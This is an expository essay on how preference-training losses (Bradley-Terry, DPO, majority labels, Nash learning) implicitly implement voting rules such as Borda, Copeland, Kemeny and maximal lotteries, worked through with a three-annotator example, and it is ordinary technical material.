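# Hidden social choice rules in how alignment pipelines weight preference contributors

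## Preference training as voting: the background

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a document fluently without being much use as an assistant. To make it one, developers collect pairs of its responses, ask people which response in each pair is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). "Preference training" covers RLHF and its close relatives.

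People disagree about which response is better, sometimes because one of them made a mistake and sometimes because they want different things. Training turns their judgments into one set of parameters, so some procedure has to settle the disagreements. A procedure that turns many people's preferences into one outcome is a voting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in eighteenth-century France. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers should use it. According to the paper, RLHF already combines preferences when the data come from diverse sources, but in an opaque or flawed way.

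### From comparisons to a trained model

The basic pipeline has three stages. In the first, developers fine-tune the language model on examples of good answers. In the second, the model generates several responses to each prompt, annotators compare them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences by scoring each response. In the third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. In production, developers usually keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

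*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how individual judgments become a formula at the reward-model stage. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores r.

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

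A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, which adds up the following term over every comparison in the dataset:

log(1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

Each record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The training loss does not take into account who made the comparison. Suppose the dataset has 100 comparisons of the same two responses, and 70 of them favor the first. If nothing else constrains the scores, the loss is lowest when the first response scores log(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than the second, which corresponds to a predicted 70% chance that the first is preferred. This gap is the same whether a hundred people made one comparison each or one annotator made all 70 of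 the favorable ones.

The last stage balances two things, a high score and closeness to the starting model. The training objective is

average score − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities over responses have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if nothing has moved. A larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use β for the penalty itself, so there the symbol runs the other way.) At the exact optimum, each response has a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(β × score).

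Suppose the starting model produces the two responses from before, with their gap of 0.85, equally often. From the same annotator judgments, the trained model gives the first response 70% of the time with β = 1 and almost 99% of the time with β = 5. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow large once the language model optimizes against it.

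Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but replaces the score with the log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The question of how disagreements get settled therefore applies to DPO too.

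Preference training is now only one of the ways developers refine a model. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, they can reward correct answers directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes preference tuning as often skipped for reasoning and agent work. Preference tuning still handles roughly what the book calls taste: tone, helpfulness, when to refuse, and what to do with a contested question. Reasonable people differ most on these matters, so the voting question remains even though preference training has a narrower role. It also remains when AI replaces human judges. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads some written principles and two responses, and its probability of choosing each response becomes training data for the reward model. *Contributor* therefore means anyone or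 anything whose judgments enter training, whether an annotator, an institution, a reward model or an AI judge.

### The vocabulary of voting

A *preference profile* lists every voter's preferences. A voting rule takes any possible profile and returns a group decision, which may be a winner, a ranking or a set of probabilities. Most elections count every voter equally, but preference training can count contributors very unequally. A contributor's *weight* is the share of the training signal that comes from them.

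The choice of rule matters even when everyone's weight is equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has a good example with 21 voters and four candidates, here W, X, Y and Z:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 5 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 7 | X, Z, Y, W |
| 6 | Y, X, Z, W |

The *Borda count* ranks options by their average rate of winning against the other options. X gets 13 of the 21 votes against W, 10 against Y and all 21 against Z. That makes 44 out of a possible 63, or 70%. Y manages 60%, W 38% and Z 32%, so X wins. (The more familiar version of the rule, with three points for a first place, two for a second and so on, gives the same totals.)

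A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Here the Condorcet winner is Y, which beats W by 13 to 8, X by 11 to 10 and Z by 14 to 7. So Borda's and Condorcet's methods would elect different candidates from the same ballots, and according to the encyclopedia, the argument over which is right has never ended. Part of the difficulty is that some elections have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank three options PQR, QRP and RPQ, then majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

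The *Copeland rule* ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Y wins three, X two, Z one and W none. A Condorcet winner always ranks first because it wins every contest. The rule ignores margins, so Y's one-vote win over X counts as much as X's 21 to 0 win over Z.

Two more rules return probabilities. A *random dictatorship* picks one contributor at random and follows that contributor's choice. With these ballots W wins 38% of the time, X 33% and Y 29%, so W is the most likely winner even though 13 of the 21 voters rank it last. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, so with these ballots Y is certain to win. In the three-way cycle above, each option gets a third.

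Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) gave maximal lotteries an axiomatic basis in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. They concede that many people would see a presidential election by lottery as a failure of democracy, but think lotteries suit small decisions that recur often, such as which song an internet radio station plays next. A language model is much closer to the radio station, because it already draws its responses from a probability distribution and may be asked the same question a million times. Conitzer and colleagues add that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, since any single answer leaves something out.

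### Weight and rule

How a pipeline treats its contributors depends on two things that are easy to confuse: how much weight each contributor has, and how the rule combines the weighted judgments.

Brandl and colleagues describe a profile by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, without listing the voters. This separates the rule from the method of setting the fractions. The same rule applies whether they come from counting heads, counting comparisons or assigning quotas to countries. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses one set of numbers for how much each person's welfare should count and another for how often each person labels each kind of query. Pooled training fits one reward model or policy to all comparisons together and ignores who made them. In pooled training, nobody sets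 the welfare numbers, and the labelling frequencies take their place.

Equal weights do not mean equal influence. Suppose 60% of the weight favors the first of two responses. A maximal lottery always returns that response, while a random dictatorship returns it 60% of the time. The minority has 40% of the weight under both rules, but that weight has no effect on the maximal lottery's result. Moving eleven percentage points of weight from the first response to the second would reverse the maximal lottery's result and shift the random dictatorship's probabilities by eleven points.

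In the earlier calculation with β, the trained model reproduced the seventy-thirty split at β = 1, as a random dictatorship would, and came close to majority rule at β = 5. This holds for two responses that start out equally likely. With more responses, the match to these rules is less exact. Setting the strength of the penalty is therefore partly a choice of voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026), which derives training losses from voting rules, similarly argues that choosing a loss is a normative decision about how to reconcile conflicting preferences, and that different losses implement different rules. A developer who recruits a perfectly representative panel has settled the weights but still has to choose the rule.

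### How preference training differs from an election

A training run still differs substantially from an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the differences.

An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, while the options in preference training are every response to every prompt that anyone might type, and annotators see only samples of these. Textbook voters rank all the candidates, whereas an annotator compares a few responses, each response reaches only a few annotators, and nothing guarantees who judges what. An election produces one or a few winners, but preference training must produce a scoring function that works on responses nobody has judged, to prompts nobody has tried. Dai and Fleisig compare this to an election that had to measure the quality of any new candidate as well as those on the ballot, which is why they treat the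 prompt and the response together as the alternative.

They conclude that preference modeling involves two problems, generalizing preferences to new outputs and deciding how to aggregate preferences that conflict. In 2024 they wrote that RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on generalization, which is reasonable as long as annotators do not meaningfully disagree. Halpern and colleagues split generalization into three problems. The reward model has to generalize from judged responses to new ones, from the collected prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users.

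These differences affect how a contributor's weight can be worked out. Because ballots are sparse, the weight may not be a single number. If nurses judge most of the medical prompts and students judge most of the homework prompts, each group has most of the influence on its own subject and little on the other, whatever its share of the total. Judgments also generalize, because the reward model computes every score with the same parameters. A judgment about one response therefore changes the scores of others, including responses on subjects the contributor never saw. Sharing parameters can even lead a reward model to contradict a unanimous preference, which no standard voting rule would do.

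I take the voting reading to be

 exact only in an idealized case, a single prompt with a full set of comparisons and a free score for every response. Elsewhere it is an approximation. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, gives a concrete instance. Its equivalence between DPO and a form of the Borda count assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the compared pairs come from the starting model in the right proportions. If a pipeline oversamples long or controversial responses, the implicit rule changes.

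### When disagreement counts as a vote

A more basic objection to this approach is that annotators may not be voters. If everyone is trying to report the same fact and some get it wrong, their disagreement is noise that the reward model should filter out. Halpern and colleagues accept this for tasks on which annotators largely agree, but they argue that when people hold conflicting values, fitting one reward model means aggregating those values.

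Which of these situations a developer is in depends on the annotators' purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible purposes.

Annotators may be an *extension* of the designers, judging cases that the designers have no time to judge. In that case, the right annotators are those who answer as the designers would, and the designers lose nothing by overruling the rest. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project. Its researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off for selecting annotators.

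Annotators may instead supply *evidence*, and what a developer needs from them depends on the question. To find out whether a medication dose is correct, a developer wants expertise, and agreement among annotators is a good sign. Taking the majority label is also defensible because, as Condorcet argued about juries, if each judge is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one judge. To find out what a community finds offensive, a developer wants a representative sample and should keep the percentages, because the goal is to estimate the spread of opinion. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant under this model. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and did not filter them by agreement.

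Finally, annotators may have *authority*, meaning that their judgments bind the developer because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote binds people who think it mistaken. Coyne does not believe that a lone crowdworker has this authority. A group might gain it if the developer chose a random or representative sample of the population and agreed to follow its judgments. Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method for classifying toxic comments in which the practitioner specifies which groups decide and in what proportion.

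The voting reading fits authority best, because there the annotators really are an electorate, and a complaint that the rule ignores a minority is a complaint of unfairness. It also fits evidence about a community, but there the test is whether the result describes the community accurately. For evidence about facts, voting is a means of getting the right answer, so a rule that gives experts more weight needs no special justification. Under extension, the loss still contains a voting rule, but Coyne holds that worries about representation are misplaced because only the designers' preferences are at stake. That seems right, but a company that trains this way cannot also claim a public mandate for the result. Coyne warns about this kind of case, in which the annotators are advertised as independent while the designers keep control.

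Real datasets rarely fit this classification neatly. InstructGPT's instructions asked annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which an annotator could take as a question about company policy, personal conviction or community standards, so the same click could express any of the three. Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions and handling each differently: designers settle style, qualified annotators judge factual accuracy, community samples judge offensiveness, and a representative body decides how to handle political controversy. As Coyne acknowledges, someone must still decide how much each dimension counts in the final model, which is another aggregation problem. The classification also rests mainly on how research papers, several from 2022 or earlier, describe and justify their own choices, so it is better evidence of what annotators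 could be for than of how companies use them now.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

In a small example of how the weights and rules work, three annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, to a single prompt. Each annotator has a fixed ranking of the responses and always answers according to it. Each also divides their comparisons evenly among the three pairs, so uneven sampling does not complicate the example.

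| Annotator | Comparisons | Comparisons per pair | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 600 | 200 | A, B, C |
| Ben | 300 | 100 | B, C, A |
| Chloe | 100 | about 33 | C, B, A |

Ana supplied more than half of the thousand comparisons, and she ranks A first. The other two contributors, Ben and Chloe, both rank A last.

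## Identifying the voting rule in a training loss

Pooling the comparisons from Ana, Ben and Chloe without their names leaves three shares. A beats B in 60% of their comparisons and beats C in 60%, because only Ana prefers A in either pair. B beats C in 90%, with only Chloe dissenting. Pooled training receives no other information about the annotators, so the voting rule is whatever turns these shares into a ranking. To identify it, one writes down the loss, finds the scores that minimize it, and determines which property of the shares decides the order of those scores.

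### The Bradley-Terry loss and the Borda count

Training with the standard loss ranks responses by their Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for an idealized case with unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each response that training can set independently of the others.

The proof is short. Let p(y, z) be the share of comparisons that y wins against z, and let σ(t) be the Bradley-Terry win probability at a score gap of t. Each pair then adds this to the loss:

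−p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))

Now raise the score of y slightly. The loss changes at a rate of

Σ over opponents z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)]

At the minimum, this rate is zero for every response, so each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Dividing a response's actual wins by its number of opponents gives its Borda score. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

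It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher r. Give every response a tie against itself, worth one half in both the predicted and the actual total. This adds the same amount to everyone and changes no ranking. The predicted total for a response with score t is now

F(t) = Σ over all responses z of σ(t − r(z))

F is the same function for every response, and it increases with t because each of its terms does. A response with more actual wins must therefore have a higher t. If a response wins every comparison, its score would grow without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues also analyze a version with a small penalty on squared scores, which always has exactly one solution and gives the same ranking.

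In the running example A has a Borda score of 0.60. B has (0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65, and C has (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. B wins, although A beats both of its rivals 60 to 40. Solving for the scores themselves, with C set to zero, gives A 1.03 and B 1.17. These are the win rates that the fitted scores predict:

| Contest | Share in the data | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
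| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

Every prediction is off by about 14 points, and the errors cancel within each response's total. The reward model predicts that B beats A, even though A won most of their direct comparisons. Auditors can check a real reward model for the same error by picking pairs with many comparisons and seeing whether the predicted winner won most of them.

B wins because it is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones, and they relay the classic complaint that this helps bland responses against distinctive ones. Whether B's win is a sensible compromise or an injustice to Ana depends on what the vote is meant to achieve. Ana supplies 60% of the data but does not get her first choice. She would need about 64% if Ben and Chloe kept splitting the rest three to one.

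The mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in roughly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the idea of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. This can be the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator was applying, so the "voters" in a dataset need not be people.

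The researchers tested both parts of this claim. In a simulation with a one-dimensional range of options, where a hidden coin flip decided the value of the highest options, the learned scores stayed close to the Borda count and differed from the average value. They then trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and checked how often each model scored a jailbroken answer (one where a trick prompt had got past the safety training) above a safe one. The model trained only on harmlessness did so 4% of the time, the model trained only on helpfulness 52%, and the model trained on both 25%. The last figure is consistent with a compromise between two blocs of voters, but many averaging rules would also produce a figure in between, so it is weak evidence for Borda in particular. The setup was also somewhat artificial, because the type of prompt revealed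 the criterion in the original data and the researchers had to relabel half of the comparisons with GPT-3.5 to hide it.

The proof assumes that each response's score can be set independently, which is not true of a real reward model with shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward function linear in fixed features cannot, in general, reproduce Borda. Borda is best treated as the loss's target rule, which a large and flexible model may approach on prompts with plenty of data.

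### The sampler picks the opponents

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it depends on how the opponents are chosen. Halpern and colleagues make this explicit in their version of the theorem. Both responses in a comparison come from some distribution D, and the score of y is its chance of beating a random draw from D. In the uniform case above, A, B and C each make up a third of the draws.

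Suppose instead that the sampler produces A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%. Counting a draw of the same response as a tie, A's score is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.555, and B's is 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.495. A now wins, even though the annotators' preferences and weights haven't changed. B led before because it beats C 90% of the time, and it is now compared with C less often. In general, A's score minus B's is 0.1 − 0.4c, where c is C's share of the draws, so B wins if C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses and A wins if it makes up less.

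In most pipelines, developers sample responses from the language model they are about to train, so a response's score depends on how it compares with what that model already tends to write. Adding poor responses to the pool helps the responses that beat them by the widest margins, and adding near-duplicates of one response can also change the result. Documentation that describes the annotators but not the source of the responses therefore omits part of what determines the result.

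The theorem also assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. Some developers instead select close or controversial pairs. In that case, each response's predicted wins still match its actual wins, but the responses no longer face the same mix of opponents, so the ranking may not match a Borda count over any pool.

### Majority verdicts and the Copeland rule

Some developers collect several judgments on each pair and train only on the majority's verdict. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like routine data cleaning.

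Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, generalized the Borda calculation by allowing any target numbers in place of the shares p(y, z), as long as the two numbers for each pair add up to the same constant. The fitted scores then rank the responses by the sum of their targets. If the targets are vote shares, the sum is the Borda count. If the target is 1 for the majority's choice and 0 for the other response, the sum is the number of contests won, as in the Copeland rule.

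When the majority is counted by comparisons, A has two wins in the running example, B has one and C has none. A therefore wins, although the annotators, weights and loss function are the same as when B won. Ana would now need only a little more than half of the data to get her preferred result.

The verdicts discard the margins, and they also don't determine how large the score gaps should be. Because A wins all its contests, its target is 100% against every other response. No finite score can reach that target, so A's score keeps rising until a penalty or the end of training stops it. How strongly the final model favors A then depends on the penalty and the length of training rather than on how divided the annotators were.

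According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments use majority labels and treat disagreement among annotators as noise. When annotators want different things, this replaces a rule that favors compromise with one that favors majorities.

### Does one label per comparison do the same?

Xiao and colleagues use this result to argue that ordinary preference training already has better properties than the Borda theorem suggests. Their central assumption is that exactly one person judges each pair of responses, which is usually the case because a second label on every comparison would double the cost of annotation. Every share is then 0 or 1, the Borda and Copeland scores coincide, and the reward model must rank a Condorcet winner first if there is one. They offer this as an explanation for why preference training works well in practice. They also call the guarantee "largely incidental",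 since it is a by-product of tight budgets, and recommend training on majority verdicts if developers collect several labels per pair.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels, which may differ from the population's. Suppose a developer keeps one comparison for each of the three pairs, drawn at random from the full dataset. A wins both of its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and B wins both of its own with probability 0.4 × 0.9, also 36%. C wins both 4% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and the responses tie. A is the Condorcet winner in the full data, but it comes first no more often than B, even though the theorem's guarantee holds in every case.

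The labels on one prompt may also come from a single person. Xiao and colleagues quote the InstructGPT procedure, in which a labeler received four to nine responses to rank, yielding 6 to 36 comparisons. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the Condorcet winner is that person's favorite, and calling the result majority rule is a stretch.

The rule is also harder to identify because a reward model does not fit each prompt separately. Across thousands of similar prompts, labels from different people update the same parameters. If each label comes from a randomly chosen labeler, the labels average out to the share of the population that prefers each response, which again produces the Borda rule. AI judges can introduce these shares more directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that under log or Brier rewards, two standard ways of grading probability forecasts, the best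 possible judge reports the proportion of people who prefer a response. A pipeline that trains on such proportions follows a Borda rule even though it has only one label per comparison.

The one-label assumption fits much of the public data, at least in form. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between annotator pools, notes that the PRISM dataset assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 provides aggregated scores without annotator identities. Few datasets keep several people's labels for each item, which makes the assumption plausible but also makes it nearly impossible to tell from the data whether the recorded winner was the majority's choice. Borda is the safer default for an auditor unless the developer can show that majority verdicts from several people went into training.

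### Losses built for other rules

If the loss determines the rule, a developer could start from a rule and construct the loss. *Differential Voting* attempts this for Copeland and for the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. In the running example, that ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts 30% of the comparisons, while B, A, C contradicts 37%. A therefore wins under Kemeny, as it does under Copeland.

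The paper's Soft Kemeny loss is σ(−yΔ/τ), where Δ is the score gap between the two responses, y is +1 if the annotator preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and τ sets how gradual the curve is. At small τ, the loss is close to 1 when the scores contradict the annotator's preference and close to 0 when they match it. The total loss therefore approximates the number of contradictions, which is what the Kemeny rule minimizes. The paper proves this for whole rankings, provided the reward model can represent the best one.

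Its Soft Copeland loss has less behind it:

−y × tanh[b(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ²

Here b controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the last term stops the gap from growing forever. The paper proves that, for one pair in isolation, the best gap favors the majority's choice. It also notes that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has this property, yet that loss produces Borda's ranking once several options interact. Soft Copeland's effect on whole rankings can be derived from its formula. When b is large and λ is small, the loss is about +1 for each contradicted comparison and −1 for each respected one. Minimizing the total therefore minimizes contradictions, so in this limit the loss targets Kemeny's ranking rather than Copeland's. Both rules put a Condorcet winner first, so the difference matters only for lower places or when there is no such winner.

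The experiments support this in a limited setting. With five to nine options and simulated preferences, Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when a stable majority existed and became erratic near ties, while the Bradley-Terry loss often missed Condorcet winners. Each option had its own freely adjustable score and no language model was involved, so it is unknown how these losses behave at scale.

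It is worth checking which voting rule a loss matches, even when the loss is familiar. *Differential Voting* calls the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − gap), "Borda-like". In the running example, the hinge loss is lowest when A and B tie, one point above C, whereas Borda puts B clearly first. Solving a three-response case by hand takes a few minutes and will reveal this kind of discrepancy.

Some voting rules cannot be implemented by a loss that uses only pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that among rules that award points by position in a ranking, only Borda can be computed from pairwise shares. Copeland can be too, since it needs only the majority winner of each pair. A random dictatorship cannot, because it depends on first choices. For example, if two voters rank three options PQR and RQP, every pairwise contest is a 50-50 split. The same is true if they rank them QPR and RPQ,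 even though Q has replaced P as one voter's favorite. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases from the pooled comparisons without knowing who made each one.

A training loss can implement random dictatorship if the developer knows every annotator's favorite response, which most datasets do not record. Xiao and colleagues sketch a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that sets the target for each pair using the proportions of voters who rank each response first. In the running example those proportions are 60%, 30% and 10%, so A's target against B is 60 / (60 + 30), or 67%. If the scores fit all three pairwise targets, β = 1 and the starting model gives each response equal probability, the trained model produces the responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, as random dictatorship would.

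### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

All the methods so far reduce the comparisons to one score per response, and a score cannot represent a cycle. *Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the score with a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that beat those of any competing model as often as possible. In practice, the competitors are versions of the model itself.

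This is a two-player game, and its equilibrium is a maximal lottery. The margin for each pair is the share that prefers the first response minus the share that prefers the second. A's margin is +0.2 over both B and C, and B's is +0.8 over C. Any mixture that includes B or C has a negative average margin against always answering A, so always answering A is both the game's equilibrium and the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved this correspondence for Nash learning and several variants.

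Maura-Rivero and colleagues' motivating example is similar to the one here. Two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Under Borda, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people like blue best. If green is removed, blue wins, even though nobody has changed their view of red and blue. The maximal lottery picks blue in both cases. In a perfect cycle, Borda produces a tie, which they expect ordinary training to break by accident when noise gives one response a slightly higher score. The maximal lottery still gives each response an equal probability.

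Knowing that a developer uses Nash learning is not enough to tell whether the Condorcet winner will be the most likely response, because developers normally keep the KL penalty and the result can depend on its strength. With a penalty of strength τ, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(w/τ), where w is its chance of beating a response from the trained model. This w is again a Borda score, but the opponents now come from the trained model instead of the original sampler. Suppose the starting model produces A, B and C equally often, and A is the Condorcet winner. At τ = 1 the trained model gives B 36.2%, A 35.8% and C 28.0%. At τ = 0.1 it gives A 63%, B 30% and C 7%. As the penalty weakens, the model produces C less often, so B's score depends less on the opponent it was best at beating. A overtakes B when C's share falls below a quarter,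 the same threshold as with the sampler.

Giving up the score also makes learning statistically harder. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares reward models with unrestricted preference models on a toy problem where a true score exists. A reward model estimates each response's score from all the comparisons that involve it, while an unrestricted preference model has to learn each pair from that pair's own labels. With the same number of labels, the preference model's guaranteed error bound can be larger, which leaves more mistakes for the language model to exploit. The comparison covers only upper bounds in a case chosen to suit scores, so it does not settle which approach does better on real disagreements. It suggests that Nash learning makes most sense when comparisons are plentiful and cycles or lost Condorcet winners are a real concern.

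### What the starting model contributes

The reward model's ranking is not yet the trained model's behavior, because the starting model's probabilities also enter the result. In logarithms, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective is a simple sum:

log(final probability) = log(starting probability) + β × score + constant

The starting model's habits thus count alongside the annotators' judgments, and β sets their relative weight. Halpern and colleagues conclude that Borda ranks the responses by how much training multiplied their probabilities, not by their final probabilities. The same holds for DPO, which directly learns the ratio of each response's final probability to its starting one.

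The fitted scores from before were 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. If the starting model produces all three equally often, then at β = 1 the trained model gives B 46%, A 40% and C 14%. If it starts at 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, the trained model gives A 61%, B 35% and C 4%, so it mostly answers A even though the annotators' vote went to B. B overtakes A only when β reaches about 4.8, and at β = 5 it leads by just 51% to 49%.

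That calculation used an even comparison pool. If the lopsided starting model also generates the pool, C makes up only 10% of the opponents and A wins the Borda count as well, with a score 0.24 above B's. At β = 5, the trained model then gives A 87% instead of 49%. The starting model affects the outcome twice, by generating the opponents and by multiplying the result. It is not a contributor in the usual sense because it provides no judgments, but when β is small, an account of who shaped the model's answers will be badly wrong if it omits the starting model.

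### From training choice to voting rule

The table below uses free scores and the volume weights from the running example. The comparison pool is even in every row except the second. The last column shows which response each rule ranks first, before accounting for the starting model.

| Training choice | Voting rule | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss or DPO on individual comparisons | Borda count | B |
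| The same, with C under a quarter of the sampled responses | Borda count against that pool | A |
| Bradley-Terry loss on majority verdicts | Copeland rule | A |
| Bradley-Terry loss, one randomly drawn label per pair | Copeland rule on the recorded labels | A 36%, B 36%, C 4%, three-way tie 24% |
| Hinge loss | No exact match; near Borda | A and B tie |
| Soft Kemeny loss, small τ | Kemeny rule | A |
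| Soft Copeland loss, large b and small λ | Kemeny rule, despite the name | A |
| Bradley-Terry loss on targets from first choices | Random dictatorship, at β = 1 with an even starting model | A 60%, B 30%, C 10% |
| Nash learning without a penalty | Maximal lottery | A |
| Nash learning with a KL penalty | Borda count against the trained model's own responses | B if the penalty is strong, A if it is weak |

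## Weight by data volume: who supplied the comparisons

In the running example, the vote shares that made B the Borda winner are averages of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each of them labeled.

Because the Bradley-Terry loss counts every comparison equally, grouping the comparisons by annotator gives

p(y, z) = Σ over annotators n of w(n) × p(n; y, z)

Here p(n; y, z) is how often annotator n prefers y to z, and w(n) is n's share of the comparisons between those two responses. Ana, Ben and Chloe each spread their work evenly over the three pairs, so their weights on every pair equal their shares of the dataset: 60%, 30% and 10%. DPO's loss is also a sum over comparisons, so it produces the same weights.

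Suppose Ana now does 700 comparisons and Ben only 200, while Chloe stays at 100. All three keep their rankings, but the Borda scores change:

| Response | Borda score at 600/300/100 | Borda score at 700/200/100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A now wins, although nobody has changed an opinion. Moving just 34 comparisons from Ben to Ana would have been enough. A would also win if Ben's total stayed the same and Ana raised hers from 600 to just over 700.

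The effect on the trained model depends on β. The reward model's predicted chance that A beats B rises modestly, from 46% to 58%. But if β is 5 and the starting model produces the three responses equally often, the trained model's share of A answers rises from about 32% to about 82%.

Chloe supplies only 10% of the comparisons, but they keep B in first place, even though her own favorite is C. If the developer deletes her 100 comparisons from the original dataset, A and B tie at 0.67. Wojtowicz and colleagues give a general rule for small changes in weight. Adding weight to one annotator's answer to one query moves the trained parameters in proportion to the difference between the annotator's probability of choosing a response and the model's. So if the model already predicts an annotator's choices perfectly, changing that annotator's weight slightly has no effect, even if they supplied a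 large share of the data.

### Drawing a labeler for every query

The same paper shows that pooled training can also be read as a lottery among the people who labeled the data. In its model, a query is a prompt with two possible responses. Each response has a list of numerical features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. Everyone shares the same features, but each person has their own coefficients. Let α be the difference between the two responses' features, and θ the coefficients that training finds. The trained model chooses the first response with probability σ(α·θ), and training comes to rest when

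average over queries of (μ − σ(α·θ)) α = 0

where μ is the share of a query's labels that favor its first response. This is the condition from the Borda proof, that predicted wins must match actual wins, with features in place of separate responses.

A person's welfare here means how much better they do than if a coin flip decided every query. It equals their coefficients multiplied by the average of (σ(α·θ) − ½) α. The training condition ensures that replacing σ(α·θ) with μ leaves that average unchanged. μ is how often the first response would win under a lottery that draws one labeler for each query, in proportion to how many of that query's labels each person supplied, and follows that labeler's choice. The trained model therefore gives every person the same welfare as this lottery (the paper's Proposition 4).

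In the running example, the equivalence holds across the three pairs together but not within each pair. Suppose users bring the three pairs equally often. The lottery reproduces the vote shares in the data, while the trained model follows its fitted predictions, which miss each share by about 14 percentage points. Over one round of all three pairs, though, both procedures choose A 1.2 times on average, B 1.3 times and C 0.5 times. If A is worth 2 points to Ana, B 1 and C nothing, she gets an average of 3.7 points per round either way.

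Corollary 1 of the paper adds the conditions that labelers always choose the response they prefer and that each person's share of the labels is the same on every query. The lottery is then a random dictatorship whose probabilities are the labeling shares. Both conditions hold in the example, so Ana, who supplied 60% of the comparisons, gets the same welfare as if she decided 60% of the queries herself. Real labelers are less consistent, and when labels are noisy, the lottery follows the drawn person's noisy choice. The difference from a true random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive.

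One loss can produce both a Borda count and a random dictatorship because of the matching of wins. The order of the scores is the Borda order. When the model samples its answers according to those scores, how often each response wins in total follows a random dictatorship.

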